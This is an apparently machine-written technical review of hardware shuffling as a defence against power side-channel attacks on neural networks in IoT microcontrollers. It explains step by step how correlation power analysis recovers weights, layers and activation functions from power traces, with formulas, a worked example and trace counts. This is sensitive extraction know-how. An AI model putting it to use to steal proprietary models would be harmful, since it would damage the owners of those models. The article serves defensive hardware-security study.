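# Hardware shuffling of neural-network operations as a defence against power side-channel attacks on IoT devices

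## What is being protected, and from whom?

Hardware shuffling helps protect a neural network's weights, the values it acquired in training, from someone who records the power use of the small device running it. On every run, a circuit in the processor puts the network's calculations in a new random order, so the attacker cannot easily tell which part of the recording corresponds to which weight. A side-channel attack recovers a secret from a physical by-product of computation, such as power use, radiation or timing. Cryptographers developed the technique in the 1990s, mostly to extract keys from smart cards and similar devices. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) showed in *CSI Neural Network* that these attacks also work on neural networks in microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers inside household and wearable electronics.

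*BLACKJACK* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) proposed a shuffling circuit for one such chip. *Secure and Private Machine Learning in Hardware* (Ganesan, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, presents the same design under the name FARO. The thesis uses a wearable health monitor as its example of a device worth defending. A company trains a network on data that nobody else has, loads it onto the wearable and sells the wearable to the public, so anyone who wants the network can buy a device that contains it.

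### The network and the chip

A neural network consists of neurons, small units of arithmetic that each turn several input numbers into one output. A neuron multiplies every input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products, adds a constant b (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The activation function lets the network learn patterns that a weighted sum alone cannot express. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. The weights then stay fixed during inference, when the network runs on new data. An eavesdropper can therefore observe the device processing the same secret weights each time it runs.

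Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. To compute a layer of M neurons with N weights each, the program uses two nested loops. The outer loop steps through the neurons, and the inner loop steps through one neuron's weights. Each inner step multiplies one input by one weight and adds the product to a running sum. This operation is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and the layer takes M × N of them. One of Ganesan's test networks, which detects spoken keywords, has three layers with 250, 144 and 144 inputs and 144, 144 and 10 neurons respectively. It takes 58,176 MACs, each with its own weight. Convolutional layers, common for images and sensor signals, need six nested loops and use each weight at many positions, but the innermost step is the same MAC.

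Ganesan designed BlackJack for the Arm Cortex-M0+, which carries out these operations one at a time, whereas a graphics processor runs many in parallel. Arm describes the Cortex-M0+ as a 32-bit processor with a two-stage pipeline, a single bus for instructions and data, and one multiplier, which chip makers can order in a version that takes one clock cycle or a smaller version that takes 32. According to STMicroelectronics' *Start your development using the Arm® Cortex®-M0+ core*, the company's STM32L0 chips run at 32 MHz, with 8 to 192 kB of flash memory for the program and its data and 2 to 20 kB of working memory. Ganesan stores each weight as a 16-bit fixed-point number (an integer with an implied binary point), because low-power devices typically lack floating-point hardware. At that size the keyword network takes about 116 kB and would fit on the larger STM32L0 chips. The thesis's network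 for heart signals, the closest match to the wearable monitor, has about 1.3 million weights and would need about 2.6 MB. Ganesan measured the speed of these networks in a simulator of the processor, so the timings for the larger ones do not show that they fit on a chip of this class.

The Cortex-M0+ has no cache and no division circuit, and both affect security. Without a cache, the fast memory in which larger processors keep recent data, every memory access takes the same number of cycles, so a given multiplication happens at very nearly the same moment in each run. (Some chips add an instruction cache outside the core, as Manuals+'s *Cortex-M0 Plus Microcontrollers Instruction Manual* notes of the STM32U0.) A MAC doesn't need division, but a program that shuffles in software does, and the software routine used instead of a circuit takes longer for some numbers than for others.

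### What a power trace records

A processor draws current whenever its wires and transistors change state, and the amount depends on both the instruction and the data. A power trace is a series of measurements, or samples, of this power use during one run of a program. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recorded a tiny four-layer network on a Cortex-M4, a somewhat larger relative of the M0+. They took four samples per clock cycle, so a trace of 24,400 samples covered about 6,100 cycles, or less than a thousandth of a second. Their firmware switched on an electrical signal just before the network started, which gave every trace the same starting point. Batina and colleagues relied on similar start and stop signals. A commercial wearable would presumably have no such signal, so an attacker would have to find the start of each run from the recording itself.

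The link between power and data is easiest to see on the memory bus, the set of parallel wires that carries values between memory and processor. Ganesan identifies it as the largest consumer of power in a microcontroller. Before each read, the chip resets every wire to 0, a step that engineers call precharging. The value then arrives, and each wire that has to carry a 1 takes up charge. The power that the read consumes is thus roughly proportional to the number of 1s in the value, its Hamming weight:

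HW(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, where each xᵢ is one bit of x

In eight bits, 127 is 01111111, with a Hamming weight of 7, and 128 is 10000000, with a Hamming weight of 1. Processing two nearly equal numbers can therefore use very different amounts of power. Processing very different numbers can also use the same amount, which is a worse problem for an eavesdropper. Of the 65,536 possible 16-bit values, 12,870 have a Hamming weight of exactly 8, and an eavesdropper could not distinguish them even with a perfect power measurement. Real measurements are far from perfect because the rest of the chip draws power at the same time.

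An attacker can overcome both difficulties by observing the same weight multiplied by many different inputs. Each product has its own Hamming weight, which also leaks. Batina and colleagues measured this leakage as the processor wrote the product back to memory. Correlation power analysis (CPA) statistically compares such measurements with the pattern each possible weight would produce.

The Hamming-weight model is an approximation that suits a particular kind of hardware. Where a wire or register keeps its old value until the new one arrives, power follows the number of bits that flip, known as the Hamming distance. Batina and colleagues pair the Hamming weight with microcontrollers and the Hamming distance with graphics processors and custom or reconfigurable chips. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated both models in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* and found the Hamming distance inherently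 better suited to attacks on networks that use floating-point numbers. Ganesan uses the Hamming weight for fixed-point arithmetic on a Cortex-M0+.

Changing currents also give off an electromagnetic field, so a small probe beside the chip can replace a connection to its power supply. Ganesan treats the two kinds of measurement as equivalent and correctly points out that the probe need not touch the device, but the experiments behind the claim were more invasive. Ganesan measured power directly, which the thesis describes as less prone to noise. Batina and colleagues used a near-field probe, but first cut open the package of their 8-bit chip to get a better signal.

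### The attacker

Ganesan assumes an attacker who owns the device or can get close enough to measure it, and who can feed it known inputs but does not disturb its normal operation. The attacker knows that the device runs a neural network and wants to learn how many layers and neurons it has, which activation functions it uses, and all of its weights. Memory protection prevents the attacker from reading the stored network directly. Ganesan sets no limit on the size of the network. Most of these assumptions come from Batina and colleagues, who also considered an attacker who already knows the network and wants the private data that a user feeds into it.

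For the health monitor, this means buying one, placing a probe by its processor, giving the monitor chosen signals and recording each run. Controlling the network's exact input is probably harder than it sounds. In the experiment by Fillo and colleagues, a computer sent the input to the chip over a data link as an exact number. A wearable takes its input from a sensor and may filter or rescale the signal before it reaches the first layer, so the attacker would need to work out what input the network received.

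Other researchers assume the attacker knows more. In *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which is about chips built to run neural networks, the attacker knows the network's hyperparameters (design choices such as the number and size of its layers) but not the inner workings of the chip. Fillo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole architecture and when the targeted multiplication happens during the run. This extra knowledge is a smaller advantage than it seems, since Batina and colleagues could count the neurons of a small network by eye from a single trace.

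*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into four profiles by the access they need: people who can only submit inputs and see outputs, people who control software on the device, people who hold the device, and people with a laboratory who can take the chip apart. Ganesan's attacker fits the third profile but does less than it allows, since attackers in that group may also try the debug port and disturb the chip to cause errors. Opening the chip's package, as Batina and colleagues did, counts as laboratory work. Oesch and colleagues also ask that any claim of security state the attacker's budget in traces, time, equipment and captured devices, and that researchers test a defence against someone who adapts to it. Ganesan describes the attacker as facing a device with no countermeasures, and much of the disagreement about BlackJack's strength is about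 what the same person would do after learning that the device shuffles.

It also matters whether the attacker has a copy of the device to practise on. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) defines a profiled attacker as one who has an identical copy of the target, uses it to model how the device leaks, and may then need only a few runs of the target itself. A non-profiled attacker has only the target and must rely on a general rule such as the Hamming-weight model. Ganesan's attack on the weights is non-profiled.

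Fillo and colleagues first practised by recording 50,000 traces while the board ran 500 different sets of random weights, so that they knew the targeted weight every time. They then fixed the weights and attacked. With 171 new traces they recovered one 32-bit weight exactly in 99% of attempts, and from 263 traces onward they always succeeded. The conditions favoured the attacker. The weight was the very first in the network, where the attacker chooses the input directly, and practice and attack used the same physical board, so differences between chips played no part. The maker of a mass-market wearable should still expect profiled attacks. The attacker has to load known weights onto the practice device, so a second wearable would not be enough by itself, but a programmable chip of the same model would be.

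### Why anyone would steal the weights

The most obvious motive for stealing a network's weights is money. Training requires expensive processors and often many attempts with different settings, and good training data costs even more. Ganesan cites a survey of AI practitioners in which 96% of projects had trouble with data quality. A rival who extracts the weights from a health monitor gets the network's accuracy without collecting any patient records. Qaiss and colleagues point out that even an approximate copy can classify nearly as well as the original, whereas a cryptographic key is useless unless every bit is right.

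Weights can also reveal the data a network was trained on. Ganesan mentions that researchers reproduced a person's photograph from a network trained on users' photographs, given only the person's name. For a network trained on medical records, even the fact that someone's record was in the training set may be sensitive. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, used the power traces of two microcontrollers to judge whether a given example had been in the training data, without recovering the weights. Their best score was 0.907, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A defence that keeps the weights secret therefore does not necessarily keep the training data private.

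A third use for stolen weights is to fool the network. An attacker with a copy can search at leisure for inputs that it misclassifies, then use them on devices in service. Oesch and colleagues note that such inputs often work even on other networks built for the same task. Ganesan's thesis gives the example of a fraudster who subtly alters a chest X-ray so that an insurer's network detects pneumonia in healthy lungs. Ganesan and colleagues give another example, of a thief who learns to evade the fraud detection of EMVCo, the body that manages the specifications for chip payment cards, but it is poorly supported. The work they cite for it is, judging by its title, about finding vulnerabilities in payment cards, and Batina and colleagues say only that EMVCo requires deep learning in security evaluations of products.

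### What lies outside the threat model

Shuffling does not protect against someone who copies a network through its ordinary inputs and outputs, because a shuffled network returns the same outputs as an unshuffled one. Such an attacker can submit many queries and train a new network to give the same answers, which Ganesan and colleagues discuss as a danger for networks offered as online services. Qaiss and colleagues describe more exact attacks that find the inputs at which individual ReLU neurons switch on or off and calculate the weights from those points, although so far these work only on fairly small or simple networks that use high-precision numbers.

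The threat model also excludes direct reading of the memory, because it assumes the manufacturer has blocked it. Ganesan and colleagues give the example of Texas Instruments' MSP430FR chips, which require a password at the debug port. On the Cortex-M0+, the debug port is optional for chip makers, and according to Arm's datasheet a debugger connected to it can access memory even while the processor is running. If the maker of the health monitor ships it with that port open, a thief can download the weights without recording any power traces. Locking the port is not always enough, since Oesch and colleagues warn that a well-timed disturbance of the power supply can bypass software-only protections. An attacker who does that is no longer just observing, and BlackJack's designers leave such attacks to other defences.

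## How do repeated traces reveal the weights when the order is fixed?

To recover a weight with CPA, the attacker predicts how the chip's power use would change from one input to the next for every possible value of the weight, then keeps the value whose predictions best fit the recorded traces. Brier, Clavier and Olivier described the method in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (2004) as an attack on encryption. They modelled power use as the number of bits that differ from a fixed reference state. On a precharged memory bus, that number is the Hamming weight.

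### Testing guesses for one weight

The attacker first runs the network D times, each with a different known input, and records a trace of every run. In their attack on a Cortex-M4, Puškáč and colleagues changed only the first of the network's seven inputs and held the other six at 0.5. The multiplications involving those six inputs are then the same in every run, so they don't add changes that the attacker could mistake for the effect of the target weight.

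Next, the attacker cuts out the target weight's slot, the stretch of each trace in which the chip handles that weight. In the traces of Puškáč and colleagues, multiplications appear as a repeating pattern, and the first one runs from sample 490 to sample 1,010, or about 130 clock cycles. It probably takes this long because their network used floating-point numbers. Fillo and colleagues, who used the same type of board, explain that a software routine carried out each floating-point multiplication, even though the chip has a circuit for this. With fixed-point numbers on the Cortex-M0+, one step of the inner loop takes only about seven cycles, including one for the multiplication.

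It is safer to leave a margin when cutting a slot out of the trace. On a Cortex-M4, *Double Strike* (2026) found that information about a weight can leak during its own MAC, during the next one, or during both. For one weight, the correct value stood out only in the following slot, so an attacker who cut out only the weight's own slot would have missed it. The paper suggests that the cause is how the chip implements its multiply-accumulate instruction.

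For every guess w and every input x, the attacker then computes the product w·x and counts the 1s in it to get a prediction. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, so 100 traces require about 6.5 million predictions, which a laptop can compute easily. The chip also moves the weight itself across the bus, but predicting that would not help, because the weight's Hamming weight is the same in every run and cannot explain differences between runs. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) gives the general rule that the target must be an operation that combines known data with the secret.

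To compare predictions with measurements, the attacker calculates the Pearson correlation coefficient for each guess:

ρ = Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[ Σ (hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² ]

Each sum runs over the traces, from i = 1 to D. The symbols have these meanings:

- hᵢ is the Hamming weight that the guess predicts for trace i.
- h̄ is the average of those predictions over all traces.
- tᵢ is the power measured in trace i at one particular sample of the slot.
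- t̄ is the average of those measurements over all traces.

The coefficient lies between −1 and 1. It is high when the measured power and the prediction are above their respective averages in the same runs. The denominator cancels the units, so the attacker does not need to know how much power each extra 1 consumes. Ganesan and colleagues use the absolute value of ρ, so it also does not matter whether the equipment registers higher power as a higher or a lower reading.

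A slot contains several samples, and the attacker does not know in advance which one has the leak. The attacker therefore usually calculates ρ for every guess at every sample and keeps the guess with the highest ρ anywhere in the slot.

### A worked example

Suppose the secret weight is 5 and the attacker has narrowed it to 3, 5 or 7. The attacker runs the device with the inputs 1, 3, 7, 9 and 13 and reads the power at one sample of the slot.

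| Input | Measured power | Prediction for guess 3 | Prediction for guess 5 | Prediction for guess 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 53 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 50 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 51 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 13 | 48 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

With the input 13, for example, a guess of 5 gives the product 65, which is 1000001 in binary and has two 1s. The power readings are invented. Each is 44 plus twice the Hamming weight of the true product, with an error of +1 in the second run and −1 in the fourth.

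The readings average 50, so their deviations from the average are −2, 3, 0, 1 and −2. The predictions for guess 5 average 3, and their deviations are −1, 1, 0, 1 and −1. Multiplying the two lists pair by pair and adding the results gives 2 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 8. The squared deviations add up to 18 for the readings and 4 for the predictions. The three correlations are:

- guess 3: ρ = −2 / √(4 × 18) = −0.24
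- guess 5: ρ = 8 / √(4 × 18) = 0.94
- guess 7: ρ = −1 / √(8 × 18) = −0.08

Guess 5 clearly scores highest, but a guess of 10 would also score 0.94. Doubling a binary number adds a 0 at the end and leaves the number of 1s unchanged, so 5 and 10 lead to identical predictions for all of these inputs. Negative inputs break this tie because doubling a negative number in the standard binary format removes a 1.

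Floating-point numbers have a similar ambiguity. They consist of a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the digits, and doubling a number changes only the exponent. In *CSI NN*, the conference version of their 2018 paper, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) therefore recovered the three parts separately and combined them into one weight. Qaiss and colleagues found exact ties even in noiseless simulations. They always chose the largest of the tied candidates, which kept their results reproducible, but this choice will sometimes be wrong.

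### What averaging does

Five traces are enough in the example only because there are three guesses and very little noise. Short lists of unrelated numbers often correlate strongly by chance. If the attacker tested all 65,536 possible weights on five traces, roughly 1,000 wrong ones would score 0.94 or more. With two traces the method is useless, because any guess that predicts two different Hamming weights scores exactly 1 or −1. In measurements by Puškáč and colleagues, right and wrong values both correlated highly when there were only a few traces, and the right ones separated from the rest after a few hundred.

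More traces help because noise cancels and the leak does not. The measured power in a run is approximately

t = a + b × HW(w·x) + noise

where a is the power that the chip uses regardless of the data and b is the extra power for each 1. "Noise" covers everything else that varies, including measurement error and unrelated activity on the chip. When the guess is right, the data-dependent part pushes the numerator of ρ in the same direction trace after trace, so its contribution grows in proportion to D. The noise pushes up about as often as down, and its total grows only in proportion to √D. Relative to the leak, the noise therefore shrinks as 1/√D, and an attacker who wants to halve it needs four times as many traces.

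For a wrong guess whose predictions are unrelated to the true ones, ρ settles towards 0, with chance deviations of about 1/√D, typically 0.1 after 100 traces and 0.01 after 10,000. The correct guess must have a higher ρ than every wrong guess. Among 65,536 unrelated guesses, the highest ρ would be about 0.4 by chance after 100 traces, so an attack that succeeds with so few traces needs a fairly strong leak.

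Some wrong guesses are harder to eliminate because their predictions resemble the correct ones. Their correlation settles above 0, and the attacker needs enough traces to see that it is lower than the true weight's. Sometimes a wrong guess is so close to the true weight that the difference hardly matters. When Batina and colleagues attacked a weight of 0.89, a wrong candidate scored higher than the correct one, but its value of 0.890625 was close enough for a working copy of the network.

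Researchers often call this process averaging, but the attacker keeps traces from different inputs separate because the method depends on the differences between them. Literally averaging traces is useful only when they come from repeated runs with the same input. Batina and colleagues averaged ten such runs for each measurement of one of their larger networks, which should reduce random noise to about a third of its original level.

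### Why the traces must line up

The calculation assumes that tᵢ comes from the same operation in every trace, a condition called alignment. Suppose misalignment pairs the same five readings with the wrong inputs, so that the second column of the table reads 48, 48, 50, 51, 53 from top to bottom. Guess 3 now scores 0.94, guess 7 scores 0.75, and the correct guess, 5, scores −0.24, so the attacker would confidently choose the wrong weight.

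Other arrangements favour other guesses, and averaged over all 120 possible orders of the five readings, the correlation of every guess is exactly 0. If the pairing is completely random, collecting more traces does not help the attacker, because the correct guess has no lasting advantage. Shuffling comes close to this, since the reading in a given slot usually belongs to another weight and another input. But in some runs the right operation lands in the slot by chance, which leaves a weaker signal for an attacker with enough traces.

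Traces are easy to align in a laboratory. Ganesan and colleagues used the ChipWhisperer-Nano, a small board for practising power analysis that combines a measuring circuit with a chip to attack. According to ChipWhisperer's documentation, the board can sample in step with the attacked chip's clock, starting on the first clock tick after a trigger signal. The 500th sample is then taken at the same point in the program in every trace, provided the program always takes the same number of cycles to get there. Fixed-point multiplications on a chip without a cache meet this condition well.

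The running time of floating-point software depends on the numbers it processes, so small differences add up and later neurons are computed at different times from one trace to the next. On their 8-bit chip, Batina and colleagues found the leak from one multiplication spread over several clock cycles. For a larger network on a Cortex-M3, they realigned the traces for each neuron they attacked, which is a routine step in side-channel work. Realignment corrects for delays because the operations still follow a known order. It does not by itself undo shuffling, since one MAC looks much like another and the attacker can't tell which weight it belongs to.

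### From one weight to the whole network

To cut a trace into slots, the attacker needs to know how the network is laid out. Batina and colleagues showed that much of this is visible in the trace. Each neuron appears as a run of similar multiplications followed by an activation function with a different shape. The attacker can count these patterns to find the number of neurons, and count the multiplications in each to find that neuron's number of weights. In one of their traces, a pattern of 20 multiplications followed by a ReLU occurs 50 times, once for each neuron in the layer.

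The duration of the last part reveals which activation function the network uses. On the 8-bit chip, Batina and colleagues timed four common functions 2,000 times each. ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average, tanh 185, sigmoid 189 and softmax 814. Tanh and sigmoid have similar averages, but the fastest tanh run took 52 microseconds and the fastest sigmoid run took 152. Tanh also takes similar times for positive and negative inputs, while sigmoid's times differ more. An attacker can therefore distinguish the two by comparing many runs. Ganesan and colleagues wrongly give these timings in milliseconds and wrongly attribute them to a Cortex-M3, but these errors don't affect the large differences between most of the functions, which the attack relies on.

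Layer boundaries are harder to see because a layer of six neurons produces almost the same trace as two layers of three. Batina and colleagues solved this by running CPA twice on each neuron whose layer was uncertain. The first time, they assumed that the neuron belonged to the current layer and based the predictions on that layer's inputs. The second time, they assumed that it belonged to the next layer and used the outputs of the neurons they had already recovered. The correct assumption produces the higher correlation because only its predictions use the numbers that the chip actually multiplied.

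The attacker then works through the network one layer at a time, because only the first layer receives its inputs directly from the attacker. Once the attacker knows that layer's weights and activation function, they can calculate its outputs for every recorded run, which are the second layer's inputs. They can reuse the same traces for the second layer because each trace covers the whole run. The attacker repeats this procedure for each layer up to and including the output layer.

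This means that later results depend on earlier ones. A wrong weight in the first layer leads to wrong inputs for the second, which makes the predictions there less accurate. Sometimes the dependence begins within a single neuron. Batina and colleagues targeted each product by itself, but Qaiss and colleagues modelled chips that leak the running sum:

zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ × xᵢ + zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the sum before the chip adds the product of weight wᵢ and input xᵢ. To predict the new sum, the attacker must know all the earlier weights of that neuron, so they have to recover the weights in order. Errors carry forward from weight to weight and from layer to layer, which becomes a serious problem in deep networks.

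### CSI NN and its replication

Batina and colleagues developed the attack on an ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller, and moved to a Cortex-M3 running at 84 MHz. On the ATmega328P, they used 1,000 traces for each weight they tested and considered weights up to 5 in steps of 0.01. The Cortex-M3 gave noisier signals, and the attack needed about twice as many measurements.

They tried the full procedure on three networks and compared the accuracy of each original with that of the copy.

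| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons, for analysing power traces | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Four hidden layers of 200 neurons, for handwritten digits | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| Three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, for small colour images | 78.47% | 78.11% |

The first network was a tool for side-channel attacks, of the kind that security laboratories use to test products. One run took 9.8 milliseconds and produced about 4.6 million samples, too many to record comfortably at once, so Batina and colleagues measured two neighbouring layers at a time. With the tenfold averaging, each trace took slightly over a second to collect. In the digit network, the recovered weights were off by about 0.0025 on average, which barely reduced accuracy.

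Ganesan and colleagues repeated the recovery of the weights before testing their own defence. Their fixed-point network had 32 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 5 output neurons, with 370 weights in total. They cut the traces into segments, applied CPA to each and recovered every weight correctly from 100 traces. Their equipment collects around 1,000 traces per second by their account, so 100 traces take a tenth of a second. They describe the attacked processor as a Cortex-M0+, the processor for which they designed BlackJack, but ChipWhisperer's documentation lists the board's chip as an STM32F030 with a Cortex-M0. The M0 is the M0+'s close predecessor, so the result probably carries over, though it was not strictly obtained on an M0+. For the number of layers and the activation functions, they rely on the results of Batina and colleagues and report no test of their own.

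They say they needed fewer traces than Batina and colleagues because they attacked fixed-point instead of floating-point numbers and measured power instead of the noisier electromagnetic field. The first reason is doubtful as a general explanation, because the image network in *CSI NN* also used fixed-point numbers, stored in 8 bits, and needed by far the most traces of the targets. When Batina and colleagues attacked a product at its full length, the correct weight reached a correlation of only about 0.1, and identifying it took around 50,000 traces. When they attacked the product after the chip had shortened it to 8 bits, the correlation rose to about 0.34 and 10,000 traces were enough. Measurement quality and the choice of target therefore seem to matter at least as much as the number format.

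After 50,000 traces, chance correlations should be only about 0.004, far below 0.1, so random noise is unlikely to be the main reason the attack needed so many traces. More likely, some wrong weights produced predictions very similar to the correct ones.

### Why more weights do not require more traces

Ganesan and colleagues report that the number of traces needed did not grow with the number of weights. Every run of their network performs all 370 multiplications in the same order, so each of the 100 traces contains one slot for every weight. The attacker analyses the first slot across all 100 traces, then the second slot across the same traces, and so on. For each weight, the noise has to shrink by the same amount before the correct guess stands out, no matter how many other weights there are.

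A larger network requires more computing. With 65,536 guesses for each of 370 weights, the attacker tests about 24 million guesses. The thesis's keyword network, with 58,176 weights, would take about 3.8 billion, which is still manageable. The work grows in proportion to the number of weights because the attacker tests each weight separately. Testing two 16-bit weights separately takes 131,072 guesses, while testing every combination of the two would take more than 4 billion.

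The number of traces needed isn't completely independent of the number of weights. An attacker who wants every weight to be right has more chances of a mistake in a larger network, and so may need some extra traces. In a separate test on 16 unshuffled weights, Ganesan and colleagues needed only 30 traces, compared with 100 for the network of 370 weights. They did not present this as a test of how the attack scales, but a small increase like this would be unsurprising. In simulations of much larger networks, Qaiss and colleagues found that the total number of weights had little effect on the number of traces, although the number of layers had a large effect.

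## How much of a real network can these attacks recover?

How much an attacker can recover depends on the chip, the number format, the depth of the network, and whether the attacker wants the exact weights or only a copy that works as well. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from a physical device. *CSI NN* reported near-perfect copies of three networks, but *SoK*, a 2024 survey of physical attacks on neural networks by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, cites it as a case where researchers recovered the first layer well and inferred that the rest would follow. Batina co-wrote *CSI NN* and both later papers, so this more modest reading is probably right.

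### An attacker with perfect measurements

Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the network's architecture and has noise-free, perfectly aligned traces. For each weight in each run, the trace holds one number, either the Hamming weight of the neuron's running sum or the number of bits that changed when the chip updated that sum. A real attacker who relies on the same leak can only do worse.

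For comparison, they simulated the same attack on AES, a widely used encryption standard, and recovered the full 16-byte key from fewer than ten traces. They then attacked a trained image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. After 150,000 traces, some of the recovered weights were still wrong.

Building a copy that classifies images as accurately as the original took far fewer traces. Qaiss and colleagues tried this on three networks that sort small colour photographs into ten classes.

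| Network | Layers | Weights | Original accuracy | Noise-free traces for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | about 550,000 | 84.45% | about 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | 92.59% | more than 200,000 |

These figures are for the Hamming-distance leak. With the Hamming-weight leak, which Ganesan assumes for the Cortex-M0+, the attack on the small classifier needed about 20,000 traces instead of 5,000.

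VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so the difference between them comes mostly from depth. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough to approximately recover the second layer, 1,000 the third, 2,000 the fourth and 5,000 the fifth, so the number needed roughly doubles with each layer. In ResNet-18, the attack failed at the second-to-last layer even with 200,000 traces, and the computation for that one attempt would cost more than $5,000 on rented processors.

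### Why exact weights are so hard to recover

One cause is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps only ten binary digits after the leading 1, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. Between 8 and 16, the gap is about 0.0078. If a neuron's running sum is 8 and the next product is 0.0030, the chip rounds the result back to 8. Another weight whose product is 0.0035 also leaves the sum at 8, so the two weights produce identical leakage in that run. The attacker can distinguish them only with an input that makes their sums round differently.

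Qaiss and colleagues measured how often this happens for pairs of weights that differ by the smallest possible step. Rounding in the multiplication alone made the two products equal for about a quarter of inputs. For the second weight of a neuron, the running sums were equal for about half of inputs, and for later weights in long sums the share approached 100%. The sum tends to grow as the chip adds more products, and rounding a larger sum can remove larger differences. AES, by contrast, is designed so that a small change in the key scrambles the result, so a wrong guess for a key byte gives predictions nearly unrelated to the correct ones.

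The other cause is that data varies less in deeper layers. CPA relies on each weight being multiplied by many different inputs, but a classifier gradually discards the details of an image until only its class remains. Some weights deep in the network are multiplied by only a few distinct values, often mostly zeros.

The attacker can partly compensate by choosing suitable inputs. With 10,000 traces, real photographs led to far fewer errors in the deeper layers than the random-noise images used in earlier attacks. This suggests that realistic heart signals would work better than random inputs against the health monitor.

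This also casts doubt on experiments with untrained networks. When Qaiss and colleagues drew the weights uniformly from −5 to 5, as an earlier attack had done, the values inside the network exceeded the 16-bit range from the fourth layer onward. With the usual starting weights for training, the values shrank towards zero. In both cases the values in the deeper layers barely varied, and every weight the attack recovered there was wrong. The trained network was easier to attack than either untrained one.

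Convolutional layers apply each weight at many positions in the image, which gives the attacker another way to find varied inputs. For each weight, Qaiss and colleagues chose the position with the most distinct input values. This made the attack on VGG-11 possible, while using one fixed position failed even with 40,000 traces. *Kraken* (2026) exploits the same reuse on graphics processors by combining the leakage from many uses of a weight. Neither technique works on a fully connected layer, where each weight has only one input per run.

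### Why a working copy is cheaper

When there is no measurement noise, an attack can choose a wrong weight only if its predictions match the leakage as well as the correct weight's do. The wrong weight is therefore usually so close to the correct one that rounding makes them hard to distinguish, and the same rounding hides the error when the copied network runs. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible step and compared the neuron's later running sums with the original ones. Within a few additions, more than 80% of the sums were identical again. ReLU removes other errors, because a slightly wrong negative total still becomes zero. Attacks can't recover a weight whose input is always zero, but that weight doesn't affect the output.

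A more serious error can occur when all inputs to a neuron are positive or zero. Reversing the signs of all its weights then barely changes the correlation, so the attack may recover the reversed set. In the last layer of the small classifier, the copy consistently got one class wrong because of this error. The attacker can find such a mistake with a few labelled images and reverse the signs again.

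In *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models*, Jap, Breier and colleagues (2024) found a similar tolerance for errors in a network with 8-bit weights. They simulated an attack on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with about 6.8 million parameters. In their most favourable unprofiled setting, the attack recovered about 81% of test weights exactly, and the copy classified 61.36% of images correctly, compared with 62.36% for the original. However, they tested each weight with its own random inputs, which avoids the loss of variation in deeper layers.

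Horváth and colleagues had come to a more pessimistic conclusion. They added random errors to the weights of several networks and found that even small ones could ruin a copy. MobileNet, a network designed for small devices, kept an accuracy of about 78% only if the correlation between the original and copied weights was above 0.9994, and they put the highest correlation attacks could achieve at 0.9975. Their errors were random changes throughout the network, whereas those in the noise-free attack came mostly from near-ties that rounding hides. The later, noise-free result is the better guide for perfect measurements. Noisy measurements can lead to larger errors, so the conclusion of Horváth and colleagues may still apply to them.

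An incomplete copy is also useful to an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, which took substantially less training data than training the whole network from scratch. The attacker can tell where to stop, which is the first layer where the best guess no longer stands out from the others.

### What noise adds

Qaiss and colleagues then added random noise to the simulated traces of the small classifier. When the noise had a standard deviation of 4 times the effect of a single 1 in the Hamming weight or distance, recovering a working copy took about 200,000 traces, up from 5,000 without added noise. At 8 times, it took about 400,000, and at 16 times, 800,000 were not enough.

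To find a realistic noise level, the researchers used BarraCUDA, a 2025 attack on the graphics processors in small devices such as smart cameras and drones. They could not read the noise level directly from its data, so they looked for the level at which their simulation matched BarraCUDA's success rate, which was 850. At that level, with 12.24 million traces, the attack on EfficientNet-B0, a trained image classifier, exactly recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second layer's.

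This noise level is realistic for a graphics processor, which performs many multiplications at once, but not for a small microcontroller. On the Cortex-M4 that Fillo and colleagues attacked, the noise at one of the most informative samples was only two to three times the effect of a single 1.

A rough calculation shows how much the noise level matters. If a product behaves like 16 random bits, its Hamming weight has a standard deviation of 2. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5, the correct guess reaches a correlation of about 0.62 and needs around 50 traces to exceed the best of 65,536 unrelated guesses. When the noise is 850, the correlation is about 0.002 and the correct guess needs more than 3 million traces. Ganesan and colleagues' success with 100 traces on a tiny network is therefore compatible with Qaiss and colleagues' finding that millions were not enough.

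### Which case IoT networks resemble

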